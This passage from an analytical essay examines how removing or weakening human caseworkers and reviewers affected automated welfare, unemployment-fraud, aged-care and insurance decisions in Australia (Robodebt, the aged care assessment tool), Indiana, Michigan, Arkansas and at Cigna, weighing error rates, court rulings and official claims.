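### What more officers could have prevented

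Robodebt had causes that no compliance officer could have fixed. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The department said the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

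The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials engaged in corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet submission. The other misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, in 2017. The Commission cleared four other people. Neither the Ombudsman nor the appeals tribunal stopped the scheme. The government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that such data could not prove a debt without further evidence.

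The manual version of 2015 and 2016 is the best evidence that a human in the loop would not have been enough. The department's use of averaging rose dramatically even though people handled the cases. Taylor could see what was wrong, but her job was to apply the rule.

Changes made in 2017 provide a rougher test. After the public outcry, the minister required a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt, and the department later made it possible for recipients to call and speak to someone. About 80 percent of people sent letters in the second half of 2016 had a debt after the department finished their reviews, compared with about 52 percent under the revised programme. Several things changed at once, and the two rates may be based on slightly different counts of cases, so the whole drop can't be attributed to staff. More human contact probably spared some people a false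 debt, but the department still used the unlawful averaging method in between 52 and 66 percent of debts from mid-2017 onwards.

Officers might also have noticed people in danger. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. One mother, Kathleen Madgwick, said an automatic system will always miss a vulnerability that isn't on the person's file, according to The Canberra Times.

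Human staff also missed signs that people were at risk. The department learned in 2015 that another man had reported suicidal thoughts, but his record lacked the marker that should have flagged this. For at least part of the scheme, the department offered staff-assisted reviews only to people with a current marker. A conversation would have given an officer a chance to notice such signs, but the officer could still have missed them. The commission concluded that removing the human element at the outset was a key factor in the harm.

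Keeping compliance officers would have made the most difference if they had also kept the old method of collecting people's actual fortnightly earnings, which was the evidence the law required. The department turned to averaging, which was unlawful, once it no longer planned to pay anyone to collect that evidence. Detailed pay records sent directly by employers might have supplied it lawfully with fewer officers, but an annual total could not.

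Changing the law to permit averaging would have made the debts legal but not fair. The woman in the example would still have received a bill for support she needed while she had no income.

To keep using the old method, however, the department would have had to investigate far fewer than 866,857 discrepancies or hire many more officers. Either choice would have removed much of the saving that had persuaded ministers to approve the plan.

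## Indiana and Michigan: benefit offices that lost their caseworkers

Indiana and Michigan automated casework before Robodebt began. Indiana kept most of its workers but stopped assigning them to particular families. Michigan used software to accuse unemployed people of fraud and involved investigators in only some of the cases.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America. Officials began planning a replacement in late 2004, according to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016). They borrowed a model from Texas called "remote eligibility". People would apply online or by telephone without having to meet a caseworker, and central offices would take over processing from county offices.

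*Governor accepts recommendation to modernize FSSA eligibility processes* (Indiana Governor's Office, 2006) put the cost at $1.6 billion over ten years, compared with $2.1 billion if the state modernised the system itself. The advertised saving of nearly $500 million was therefore relative to another modernisation plan, not to Indiana's existing spending. The governor's office promised that clients could still see a caseworker in person, and said that the employees who stayed with the state would be "freed from paper-pushing" and have more time to help people.

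In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and a group of partner companies. About 2,200 state employees worked on eligibility, and two-thirds of them moved to the contractors in March 2007, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers switch* (2007). The Indianapolis Business Journal reports that other caseworkers had started leaving in 2005 because they expected the governor to outsource their work.

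Federal law allowed only state employees to authorise food stamps (now SNAP), so the third who remained state employees kept the final decision. Indiana therefore still had a human in the loop, but that person now relied on a file other people had put together.

### From one caseworker to a queue of tasks

The new system had no individually assigned caseworkers. Government Technology's *Indiana welfare automation project* reports that anyone who answered the telephone could work on any case.

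Suppose a mother applies for food stamps, faxes a payslip, and calls a week later to say that her employer has cut her hours. If she has her own caseworker, that person handles all of this and knows the payslip is out of date. If her case goes into a shared queue instead, one worker scans the payslip, another takes the call, and a state employee who has never spoken to her makes the decision. Each can do their task properly without anyone connecting the call to the payslip. If someone files the payslip under the wrong name, the next worker sees only a missing document and has no reason to think she sent it.

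The queue let people apply at any hour, and clients did not have to wait for one particular employee to return from leave. In *Caseworkers vs computers* (2013), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks granted that automated systems could at best spare applicants some of the judgement, stigma and intrusion that come with having a caseworker. She later wrote about Indiana in her book *Automating Inequality*.

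The queue also made collusion harder. Eubanks recalled in NPR's *'Automating Inequality'* that Daniels kept citing a case in which two caseworkers had conspired with recipients to take about $8,000. She came to believe that breaking the relationship between caseworkers and families was one of the plan's aims. The sum was tiny compared with the $1.3 billion contract, but the worry had some basis. A caseworker who knows a family well enough to spot a mistake can also do it favours, as Boston's housing staff did for the tenants they preferred.

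Problems appeared as soon as IBM introduced the system in 12 pilot counties, but the state still extended it to 59 of its 92 counties. In March 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including misfiled scans, incomplete data, letters that never reached clients and high staff turnover. Any welfare office can have these faults, but they do more damage when workers take cases from a queue, because the next worker has only the file to rely on.

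IBM agreed to a corrective plan that added 350 employees, for a total of more than 2,600 private workers, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *IBM on notice over Indiana welfare deal*. Even without the state's remaining staff, that was more people than the state had used for eligibility work before the contract. But demand had also grown because unemployment more than doubled in the recession, so the larger workforce may still have been too small.

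But adding people had not sped up applications by September 2009, according to Anne Murphy, who ran the state's human services agency. She also acknowledged in the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Official admits welfare privatization lacks personal touch* that caseworkers and recipients had too little face-to-face contact.

### Denials for "failure to cooperate"

Many applicants lost benefits for "failure to cooperate". A worker who sees only that a document or a call is missing can't tell a refusal from a missed appointment. According to The Nation, some applicants spent 20 or 30 minutes on hold, ran out of mobile phone minutes, and were then denied because they could not receive the return call.

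Omega Young, who had ovarian cancer, missed an appointment in 2008 to renew her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. She had called her local office to say she was in hospital. The state still ended her benefits for failing to cooperate, and she lost her food stamps and her free transport to medical appointments. Young died on 1 March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

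According to NPR's account of Eubanks's research, there were one million denials in the first three years, 54 percent more than in the previous three. That increase isn't a measure of the system's errors, because the recession brought many more applications and some of the extra denials were correct. The federal audit of food stamp cases is a better guide, since it covered a sample of denials and terminations as well as payments. The figures below come from USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2009* (2010).

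| Fiscal year | Wrong denials and terminations, Indiana | Same, US average | Payment errors, Indiana | Same, US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5.90% | 10.94% | 6.94% | 5.64% |
| 2008 | 13.62% | 10.96% | 7.51% | 5.01% |
| 2009 | 13.69% | 9.41% | 7.13% | 4.36% |

Indiana's rate of wrong denials and terminations more than doubled in a year, while its payment error rate barely changed. An official who watched only payment errors would have missed most of the deterioration.

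The audit covers the whole state, including the 33 counties that never got the new system, so it may understate what happened in the other 59. It also can't separate the effects of the queue from those of the recession and the floods that hit Indiana in 2008. But the recession was national, and the US average for wrong denials stayed flat in 2008 and then fell. Some states without Indiana's contract did much worse, including Michigan, at 28.37 percent in 2009, so a high rate alone does not point to automation. The sudden jump in Indiana is stronger evidence. (A figure of 18.2 percent for mishandled claims, which appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract*, matches neither federal measure.)

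### Cancellation and the court cases

In September 2009 Indiana adopted a "hybrid" system that kept much of the technology but moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave clients more contact with staff. The state and IBM could not agree on a price for the change, and in October the state cancelled the contract, less than three years after signing it. IBM had received more than $437 million in fees.

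Indiana and IBM sued each other. "Neither party deserves to win this case," the trial judge wrote in 2012, according to Law360 (2012). He blamed both misguided policy and corporate ambition, and awarded IBM $52 million in all. He also found that the state had benefited from the project through lower administrative costs, less fraud and a paperless system that it could keep using.

The Indiana Supreme Court overruled him in 2016 on the main issue. It held that IBM's many failures, including persistent delays, were together a serious enough breach to justify cancellation. IBM had argued that the state's plan to reduce face-to-face meetings was the real problem. The court did not decide whether the plan was good, but noted that IBM would presumably not have signed the contract if it had thought the plan unworkable.

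In 2019 the court upheld damages of $128 million for the state, which left IBM owing $78.2 million after deducting what the state owed it (David, 2019, *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*). Of the damages, $125 million was for the cost of moving to the hybrid system, which needed more staff and office space. The contract capped direct damages at that amount, so the full cost may have been higher. One justice dissented because he thought Indiana had chosen a different and more expensive system and should pay for it. The move cost at least a quarter of the saving the governor had announced.

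The hybrid's early results were good. Indiana's payment error rate fell from 7.1 percent in 2009 to 2.6 percent in 2010, well below its level before IBM arrived, and federal officials gave the state a $1.6 million bonus. State officials credited the hybrid, according to WFPL's *Indiana rewarded for reducing food stamp errors*. But they had an interest in blaming IBM for the earlier errors, and payment accuracy had been improving nationally. The payment error rate, which had changed little under IBM, also doesn't measure the wrongful denials that had risen sharply.

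Indiana's SNAP payment error rate rose again last year, which could cost the state more than $140 million a year as soon as 2027, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Indiana SNAP payment error rate rises* (2026).

### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It reportedly laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, around the same time. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back as far as 2007.

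A fully automated case went through these steps:

1. MiDAS flagged a conflict between what a claimant had reported and what an employer had reported. It could stop any current payments.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. One question was whether they had intentionally given false information.
3. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, or gave answers that the program's rules did not accept, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud.
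4. The agency demanded the money back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Someone accused over $2,000 in benefits could owe $10,000.
5. If the person did not pay, the agency could take money from their wages and tax refunds.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) confirms the stopped payments, the questionnaire and the fraud penalties in a response to auditors.

Like Robodebt, the process left claimants to prove that they owed nothing, but it also accused them of dishonesty. Two conflicting records may show that someone was overpaid, but neither the conflict nor an unanswered questionnaire shows that the person meant to cheat. An investigator could at least have asked the claimant to explain what happened.

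Many of the conflicts were not real. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency sometimes averaged them across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay. Even claimants who reported faithfully could be accused of fraud. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin who worked part-time while on benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. A person who added the two weeks together would probably have seen why the figures differed. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name.

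### What the state's review found

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state began to re-examine them under pressure from Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman. It cleared the claimant of fraud in 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The often-quoted 93 percent error rate comes from these figures.

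The final rate was lower. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

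Together that makes about 44,000 wrong findings. The state said it had accused 49,910 people, some in more than one case, and was refunding more than $20.8 million.

In most of the reversed cases, the state concluded that the person had received too much money but had not intended fraud. In others, the person had not earned the wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. If the state's account is right, MiDAS often detected incorrect payments but usually gave the wrong reason for them. But the state was reviewing its own decisions and had some reason to prefer that account.

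A state audit found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so that figure is weak evidence about findings that were not appealed.

### Comparing the two reversal rates

Investigators may have prevented about half of the errors, which would explain the gap between 85 and 44 percent, but the two groups of cases could also have differed from the start. Perhaps the software kept the simple mismatches, of which only 15 percent were real fraud, and referred more suspicious cases, of which 56 percent were. In that case, the rates would match those in the table even if investigators had approved every referral without reading it.

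The comparison could also understate what investigators did. The review covered only findings of fraud, so it left out claimants whose cases an investigator closed after looking at the flag, and nobody can count them. Investigators may also have received the harder cases.

It is also unclear how much work the staff did on each case. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report from May, described about 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement". By August the state reported 22,589 cases that had gone to an investigator, so it had either reclassified some cases or counted them differently.

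The interim report also gives a reason to doubt that the staff checked very thoroughly. By then the agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 findings in this group (47.5 percent), and 72 percent of those reversals involved averaged wages. Staff had taken part in these cases and still missed the bad figures. Australian officers had the same trouble when they had to apply averaging by hand.

To measure the value of its investigators, the agency would have had to send them a random share of flagged cases, let the software decide the rest, and count the cases investigators closed as well as those in which they found fraud. The review is strong evidence that the software should not have decided fraud alone, but without such a test it is weaker evidence that the investigators helped. Whether or not they did, a 44 percent reversal rate is far too high for accusations of fraud.

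### After MiDAS

The agency said that it stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and that trained staff now made them all. But in 2016 John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, said that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically (Michigan Public, 2016). An agreement in a federal lawsuit made the change binding in February 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action by people it had falsely accused.

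MiDAS stayed in use, with people making the fraud decisions, until Michigan replaced it with MiUI on 9 November 2026. Bridge Michigan had earlier reported a $78 million contract with the consulting firm Deloitte for a new system. MiUI handles routine work such as new claims and weekly reports so that staff can give more attention to complicated cases, according to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026). Indiana's governor made a similar promise in 2006. MiUI is less than a month old, so it is too early to tell whether Michigan's staff will have more time for complicated cases.

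## Assessors who may not change the algorithm's result

Indiana and Michigan separated staff from the people whose cases they handled. Australia's home care programme still has a trained assessor talk to each older person who applies, for up to three hours if the case is complex. But since 1 November 2025, the assessor may not change the level of ongoing funding that the software produces, even when it looks clearly wrong.

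The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as help with showering and dressing so that older people can stay out of residential care. The software, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), is a digital questionnaire with an algorithm attached. The organisations that carry out the assessments have five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. The government was therefore still paying for assessors' professional judgement when it limited what they could change. Any large saving would have to come from the care budget rather than assessors' pay.

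### From the interview to a funding level

The assessor visits or phones the applicant and asks about health, mobility, memory and living circumstances. The questionnaire contains 11 validated clinical tools, including tests of mobility and cognition and a depression scale, and the assessor uses whichever fit the case. The assessor then runs the algorithm, which places the person in one of eight ongoing funding levels or classifies them as ineligible. An assessment delegate checks the completed form and makes the formal decision.

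Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe how the algorithm reaches a level. It starts with what the person can do, then accounts for how well their current help meets their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's case more complicated than those of others with similar abilities and help.

The department says the tool follows rules and is not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025). This is mostly right, since the software applies a fixed formula and does not learn from new cases. But in an email in the released papers, an official explains that the compounding factors are regression equations, which the Aged Care Rules 2025 do not set out. Regression weights are normally estimated from data on past cases, so at least part of the formula probably came from statistics rather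 than from a rule somebody wrote.

Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Julia Atkinson, who runs home support operations at the department, told senators that including the notes was "not practical", according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. She said the notes help the assessor write a support plan, which recommends services to the person. The notes can therefore influence how someone spends the money but not how much they get.

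Suppose a widow with dementia can still climb the stairs, wash and dress. The assessor notes that she has left the stove on twice this month, and that the son who looks in every evening is about to move away. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission from the sector's independent watchdog, argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical independence at the start. The algorithm can steer her towards a low level of support before it considers her memory. An assessor with an override could take the stove into account and raise the level, but a fixed formula can only use answers to questions that its designers thought to ask.

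About 24 percent of assessments take place by telephone, which makes the form's gaps harder to notice. Assessors have repeatedly told the Inspector-General that older people understate how much help they need, and an assessor on the telephone has little evidence to check a claim like "I manage fine".

### How urgent is urgent?

A separate set of rules decides how long the person waits for a place. It adds up points:

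| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Urgent need for home support services | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Has waited more than six months and lives in a small rural town or a remote area | 1 |

Someone with five points or more counts as urgent and should get care within a month. Four points means high priority, and two or three means medium. People with one point or none are "standard", with an estimated wait of seven to eight months.

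The widow lives alone and has dementia. If she needs help urgently, she scores four. To reach five, she would also have to be Indigenous, be at risk of homelessness, or have already waited six months in a rural area, so most Australians cannot reach the top category however bad their situation is. At the end of 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue counted as urgent, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care.

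The problem was clearest for people with motor neurone disease, who can lose the ability to move and breathe within months. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the tool repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. An assessor could have recognised that urgency from the diagnosis alone, but the Rules had to be amended, in June 2026, to give everyone with the diagnosis five points. People with other fast-moving illnesses still depend on the ordinary count.

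### How assessors lost the override

The designers at first let assessors override the tool's results. In 2022 assessors tried a version that allowed this on actors playing older people, in a trial overseen by Flinders University. The department then ran a three-month national trial in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing hired the consultants Taylor Fry to assess whether those data were good enough to build a classification system on. Their review, which is among the department's papers, mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 and not set funding directly. They called it prudent to run such systems "without direct funding implications for a period" before full implementation. They said their scope did not include judging whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.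 They found that assessors had hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

The department can partly answer this caution, because it completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, before the algorithm's result became binding, and used them to revise the algorithm. But according to Liao, it emerged at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both accounts could be true if officials tested the algorithm on old assessments but never tried the final version on new applicants. Old assessments can show how the algorithm would sort people, but they are less useful for showing whether those people could then live safely on the money.

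Officials told senators that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. When asked who made it, Greg Pugh, head of the department's home support division, said it was "made by government". But according to HelloCare, official guidance in May 2025, a year after that budget, still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results.

On 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, the department issued a revised manual that limited overrides to residential care and a few short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use an override to move someone from, for example, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. Officials telephoned the assessment organisations with prepared talking points, which cited legal guidance that the Rules did not allow a different level. The department made no exception for First Nations people.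 The override button stayed in the software, and the department planned to monitor who used it.

The government made this decision in a budget round, but governments settle most big programmes that way because they need funding, so the aim was not necessarily to save money. Officials have said the reason was that the old assessments were unequal. The Inspector-General's view is that the algorithm was meant to deliver consistency but that, like several other features of the programme, it also rations care and limits spending. That seems the fairest reading of the public evidence, because it describes what the rule does, and the papers that would show what ministers wanted are not public.

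### What is left for the assessor to decide

David Pocock, an independent senator, asked the officials, "So what's the point of the assessor delegate if they can't override the tool?" Atkinson replied that delegates were "a point of check and balance within the assessment", because they make sure that assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to. She said the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately.

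This is a real check, of a kind that Robodebt's automated process lacked. Since the launch, the government has also let delegates send a completed form back to the assessor if they spot an error.

But it checks only the answers. In the widow's case, every answer may be correct and the result may still leave her unsafe, and then neither the assessor nor the delegate has anything to correct. An assessor who disagrees with the level can change it only by going back and skewing the answers. A conscientious assessor might be tempted to do this, which would be hard to detect and would spoil the data the department needs to improve the formula.

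The ban on overrides also deprives the department of information. The software prompts anyone who overrides a result to give a reason, so allowing overrides for a time would have given the department a list of cases in which experienced staff thought the formula had failed. Officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged a result. Without override records, they would have to learn about failures from complaints.

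### The department's case for consistency

Pugh told the senators that "the old system wasn't working", and he had evidence. Under the previous programme, Home Care Packages, assessors had wide discretion, and people with similar clinical needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20 to 25 percent of packages at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 percent. Some people got more than they needed, he said, and the programme built up $4 billion in unspent funds.

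The department also says that aged care money is limited, and that giving it to someone who won't use it leaves less for people in the queue. Under the algorithm, two people with the same needs should receive the same amount whether they live in Perth or Hobart. Officials argue that assessors still use clinical judgement to choose the tests and interpret what they see, and that an applicant who disagrees can ask for a review. The minister, Sam Rae, has said the tool is "doing a good job".

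The gap between 20 and 60 percent is the strongest part of this argument. Some places have older and sicker populations, but it is hard to believe that need alone explains such a large difference. The gap looks like the arbitrary side of the discretion Lipsky described. An applicant with a strict assessor had little chance of finding out what a generous one would have given.

The unspent $4 billion is weaker evidence because the total doesn't show why the money went unspent. Assessors may have been too generous, but people also leave money unspent when no local provider has staff available or when they are saving it for a bad month.

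A consistent formula can also be inaccurate. If it undercounts the risks of dementia, it does so for every applicant with dementia in the country, while a hundred assessors with different blind spots will at least make different mistakes. A uniform mistake is easier to fix, though, because one change to the Rules corrects it everywhere, as the amendment for motor neurone disease did. But someone has to find the mistake first, and assessors are best placed to do that.

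The Inspector-General of Aged Care adds that Australia routinely trusts clinicians in the rest of its health system to decide who needs support. She also questions whether tight funding saves money overall. Supporting a person at home costs the taxpayer around $30,000 a year, against about $123,000 in residential care. Each person who enters residential care a year early because of a low funding level therefore costs about $93,000 more. She has heard of such cases but doesn't say how many there are, so nobody can yet compare their total cost with the algorithm's savings.

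### Reviews, complaints and the missing error rate

An applicant has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider a decision. By early 2026 the department had received about 800 requests and finalised 181, of which 24 (13 percent) ended in a different decision.

The figures had changed considerably by early June. Liao counts 989 requests, of which the department had finalised 606. It varied or set aside 132 decisions and affirmed 92. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 without a listed outcome. The department had therefore changed the decision in 22 percent of finalised requests, or 59 percent of those in which it is known to have affirmed or changed the decision.

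Pugh told senators in June that assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since November and that only 0.5 percent of people had asked for a review, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. He said assessors complained less about the outcomes than about being unable to change them.

None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate. As with Michigan's fraud appeals, people who ask for a review are not typical, so 59 percent is probably too high an estimate. The 0.5 percent is probably too low, because some people who get too little will not ask. Reviewers presumably work under the same Rules, so an affirmed decision may mean only that the assessor filled in the form correctly.

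The increase in requests for review is more informative. There were 170 in all of 2024–25 and almost six times as many in the first seven months of the new system. The department completed at least 200,000 assessments in the earlier year too, so a larger number of assessments can't explain much of the increase. Publicity and unfamiliar rules may explain some of it.

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of what it considers wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Its members earn more when their clients have more funding, so its count should be read with some caution. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine has less at stake. In April 2026 it warned ministers that the tool does not adequately measure frailty, which it called the leading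 predictor of hospitalisation and death in older Australians. It also said the tool misses early nutritional risks and does not screen properly for elder abuse.

Another article in Aged Care Insite points out that each of the 11 clinical tools has its own error rate and argues that the errors compound when the algorithm combines them. The errors could also partly cancel out. More convincingly, the article also says that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people later need. Without such a study, neither side can say how good the algorithm is.

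The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The public could not tell how answers led to results, and the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations. The report is good evidence about how the department ran the system, but not about the formula's accuracy, because the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong one.

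The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because a formula that experts can inspect is still opaque to people who have never seen it. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could reproduce a result from that information.

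### Attempts to restore the override

On 2 July 2026, before the Ombudsman had acted, the Senate passed a bill to restore human override, with only the governing Labor party opposed (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill would let qualified assessors replace a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to seek a backdated reassessment. The bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

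Rae said the bill would cost between $6 billion and $11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. Reassessing people would account for part of the cost and most of the delay. The rest of the cost would have to come from higher funding levels, so the minister evidently expected assessors to disagree with the algorithm often and at high cost. That could mean assessors are too generous, as the department says they used to be, or that the algorithm gives many people too little.

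According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors correct results only when they are too low. New Zealand's law similarly favours the client. This bias protects applicants, but it also means every override costs money, and it does nothing about the overgenerous awards the department wanted to stop.

The three-month review that the government announced in June left out human oversight, according to *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026). On the day of the Senate vote, Rae promised that delegates could refer unusual cases to the head of the department, who could then use discretion. He expected this to help a "small number of people". The Inspector-General of Aged Care thought the plan fell well short of a human override.

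Its value will depend heavily on how many cases are referred. Assessors complete more than 40,000 assessments a month, so if delegates referred 1 percent of them, the department would have to decide over 400 hard cases every month, and the officials deciding them would never have met the applicants.

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its own plan. It expects the new route to open in January 2027, for exceptional circumstances only. An independent review of the funding and priority formulas should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

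### The same change in Arkansas, and a larger one to come

Arkansas made a similar change in 2016. Nurses had used their own judgement to set the weekly hours of home care that disabled and older people received under Medicaid. The state kept the nurses' visits but had an algorithm sort people into groups based on the answers given at those visits, and each person received the number of hours fixed for their group. Officials defended the change much as Australia's do, as a fairer replacement for subjective decisions. Many people lost hours although their health had not improved, and nurses could not restore those hours.

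Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of some of these people. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method. The following year, a trial judge struck down the method because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling did not bar algorithms from setting care hours or find that the nurses had set them better.

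The lawsuit also uncovered coding errors, separate from any flaw in the formula's design. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software left out some problems related to diabetes and handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which mostly reduced people's hours. A nurse who knew a patient could see that the hours were too few, but she couldn't tell whether a policy or a bug was the cause, and she had no power to correct either. The errors were found only when lawyers questioned the people behind the system. Australia's published figures can't rule out similar errors, which is a practical reason to let outsiders reproduce the results.

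Australia plans to use a similar approach in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. An assessor would work through the structured I-CAN questionnaire, and software would calculate a budget from the results. Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argues that giving an algorithm control of this care and removing people from the process will damage lives.

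The government is more open about wanting to save money here. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that a bill the Senate debated in August 2026, with the opposition's support, largely kept the cuts proposed in the May budget. The budget forecast that these would save $37.8 billion over four years. That figure covers the whole package, so it does not show how much the new assessments would save. But the forecast gives officials a reason to refuse assessors an override, since every increase an assessor granted would reduce the savings.

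## Reviewers without enough time or practice

Australia's aged care assessors can spend three hours with an applicant but can't change the result. Reviewers in other systems have the authority to change any result, but they get only seconds to look at it or have lost the practice needed to see what is wrong. The organisation can still truthfully report that a person approves every decision.

### Cigna's bulk denials

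Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had its doctors review claims in bulk using a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

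Doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials over the two months. At five minutes each, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 75 doctors for that period.

Former employees described the process this way:

1. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considered each one medically necessary.
2. Software compared the codes on a bill with the list. If they matched, Cigna paid.
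3. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial.
4. A medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employed to review claims, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50.

Under the old process, a nurse and then a doctor handled each denial, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna simply paid many small bills. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the new system, said that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Signing denials in bulk let Cigna refuse claims too small to justify a doctor's attention, much as Robodebt pursued debts too small to justify an officer's time.

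In a 2014 presentation, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. The estimated savings were around $135 per denial, less than a proper review would have cost.

Some claims would have been refused even if reviewers had had more time. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a blood test is how a doctor would find one. This second doctor had evidently considered the records and still applied the rule behind the list. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

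### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

In its published reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that 94 percent of the claims it checks are paid automatically. Cigna says the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. It also says that the patient's doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and that patients who used a provider in Cigna's network should not get a bill. In an earlier version of the reply, Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as software but "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm".

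Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say they rejected claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers in the records.

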